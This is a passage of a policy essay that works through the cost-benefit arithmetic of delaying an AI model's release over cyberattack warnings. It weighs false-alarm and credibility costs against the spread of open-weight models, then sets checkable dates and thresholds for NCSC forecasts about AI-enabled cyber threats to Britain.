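A warning does not have to be probable to be worth acting on. A precaution pays when

*probability of the harm × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the precaution.*

Suppose delaying a model would cost a company $50 million. The feared attack would cost society $10 billion, and the delay would prevent 20 per cent of that, or $2 billion. The delay's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of the attack is above 2.5 per cent ($50 million ÷ $2 billion).

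Suppose each delay costs $50 million and would prevent a $2 billion loss if the warning is right. Delaying then breaks even when a warning has a 2.5 per cent chance of coming true. At that probability, 39 out of 40 warnings will not come true on average. Someone who looked back at those 39 would see a long list of failed warnings, even though the decisions to delay had broken even. If each warning had a 5 per cent chance, 19 out of 20 would still fail on average, but delaying would save twice what it cost.

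This calculation probably underestimates the cost of delay. A company can easily count its own lost sales, but a delay also hurts the people who would have used the model, including defenders who would have used it to find flaws. If those losses bring the total to $250 million, the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent. Seven in eight warnings at that level would still not come true, but a warning with a 5 per cent chance of coming true would no longer be worth heeding.

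Lost credibility is another cost, and it falls due only when the harm does not come. If each apparent false alarm makes people ignore later warnings, and this costs society another $100 million, the delay pays only when

*p × $2 billion > $250 million + (1 − p) × $100 million,*

where *p* is the probability of the harm. That gives a threshold of about 16.7 per cent, or one in six. Nobody has measured what a false alarm costs in credibility, so the $100 million is only an illustration. A speaker can reduce the cost by stating the probability beforehand, since people have less reason to feel misled when a harm with a stated 20 per cent chance fails to appear.

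The share of the loss that a delay prevents can matter even more than the delay's cost. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that it was no longer possible to keep strong hacking abilities from malicious people. If open-weight models arrive so soon that a $250 million delay prevents only 5 per cent of the loss, the delay is justified only if the attack is at least 50 per cent likely, even before counting the damage to credibility. At 2 per cent, the delay would save only $200 million even if the attack were certain, so it could not be justified at any probability. Uren's argument is strong against long delays with no other purpose, but weaker against a delay of a few months in which defenders repair the most important software, because those repairs also protect against the open models that come later.

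The loss is uncertain too. If it were $100 billion and the delay prevented 20 per cent of it, even the $250 million delay would be worth its cost at a probability of 1.25 per cent. Imagining a large enough disaster can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, so whoever does the calculation should say where the loss figure comes from.

The probability and the loss must also refer to the same event. The NCSC's 80–90 per cent does not apply to a $10 billion loss, because its forecast covers a ransomware attack of any size. For comparison, Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of the attack it suffered in 2025 at about £196 million. Neither AISI nor the NCSC has given a probability for a $10 billion attack, and a government that wants to use the rule should ask them for one.

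Some precautions are worth taking whether or not the new warning is right. Constantin cites a government estimate that malicious cyber activity already costs British organizations £14.7 billion a year. Measures that prevented 1 per cent of that would save £147 million. Among large organizations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Most of the NCSC's advice deals with weaknesses like these, so deciding to follow it is much easier than deciding to delay a model.

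### Fixing dates to look back

Anyone who plans to check the predictions below should choose the dates and measures now. Most of the predictions come from the NCSC's forecasts, but the numerical thresholds needed to check them do not.

| Prediction | Look back on | Stated probability | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models match the Astra models at hacking | 31 December 2027 | "Likely", about 55–75% | One solves Zero Energy or an equally hard test | AISI tests the best ones and none does |
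| Models this capable break into British company networks | 31 December 2027 | "Possible – perhaps likely" | Investigators confirm at least 20 cases without human guidance | Such models have been openly available for six months, with fewer cases |
| Britain sees an unprecedented rise in incidents | NCSC review of the year to August 2027 | "Real prospect" | More than 204 nationally significant incidents | 204 or fewer |
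| Ransomware with AI-powered malware hits British critical infrastructure | 31 December 2028 | "Highly likely", about 80–90% | Investigators confirm a case in which the malware used an AI model during the attack | No confirmed case |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | 31 December 2028 | "Likely", about 55–75% | The NCSC links at least 100 British break-ins to this | Fewer than 100 |

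If open-weight models take until late 2027 to catch up, or if investigators cannot find out which models the attackers used, the second prediction will not have been tested by its original date and will need a later one.

The third prediction needs a threshold above the latest figure. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before. A drop that large may partly reflect a change in what the agency counts, so the checker should confirm that the definition has stayed the same. A rise from 80 to 200 would make alarming headlines, but it would only return the number to about where it was two years earlier.

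The ransomware prediction is probably the easiest to fulfil. If incidents affecting critical infrastructure continue at the rate of early 2026, there will be about 1,000 more by the end of 2028, and any one of them could be enough. The malware must use an AI model during the attack, so criminals who merely wrote their code with a chatbot would not count. A confirmed case would still be weak evidence of large-scale harm. A separate prediction about size would be more useful, such as that an AI-assisted attack will cut off an essential service to at least 100,000 people for more than a day.

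The last prediction comes from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by Horne. The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. That forecast is hard to include because states hide such operations and outsiders could disagree about what counts as routine.

One miss would not discredit the NCSC. The midpoints of the probability ranges it gave for its forecasts about ransomware, old technology and hostile states are 85, 65 and 85 per cent. If the forecasts were independent, there would be only a 47 per cent chance of all three coming true. The chance should be somewhat higher, because cheap and capable open-weight models would make all three more likely, so they are probably not independent. Two or three misses would be a good reason to trust the agency's next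 forecast less.
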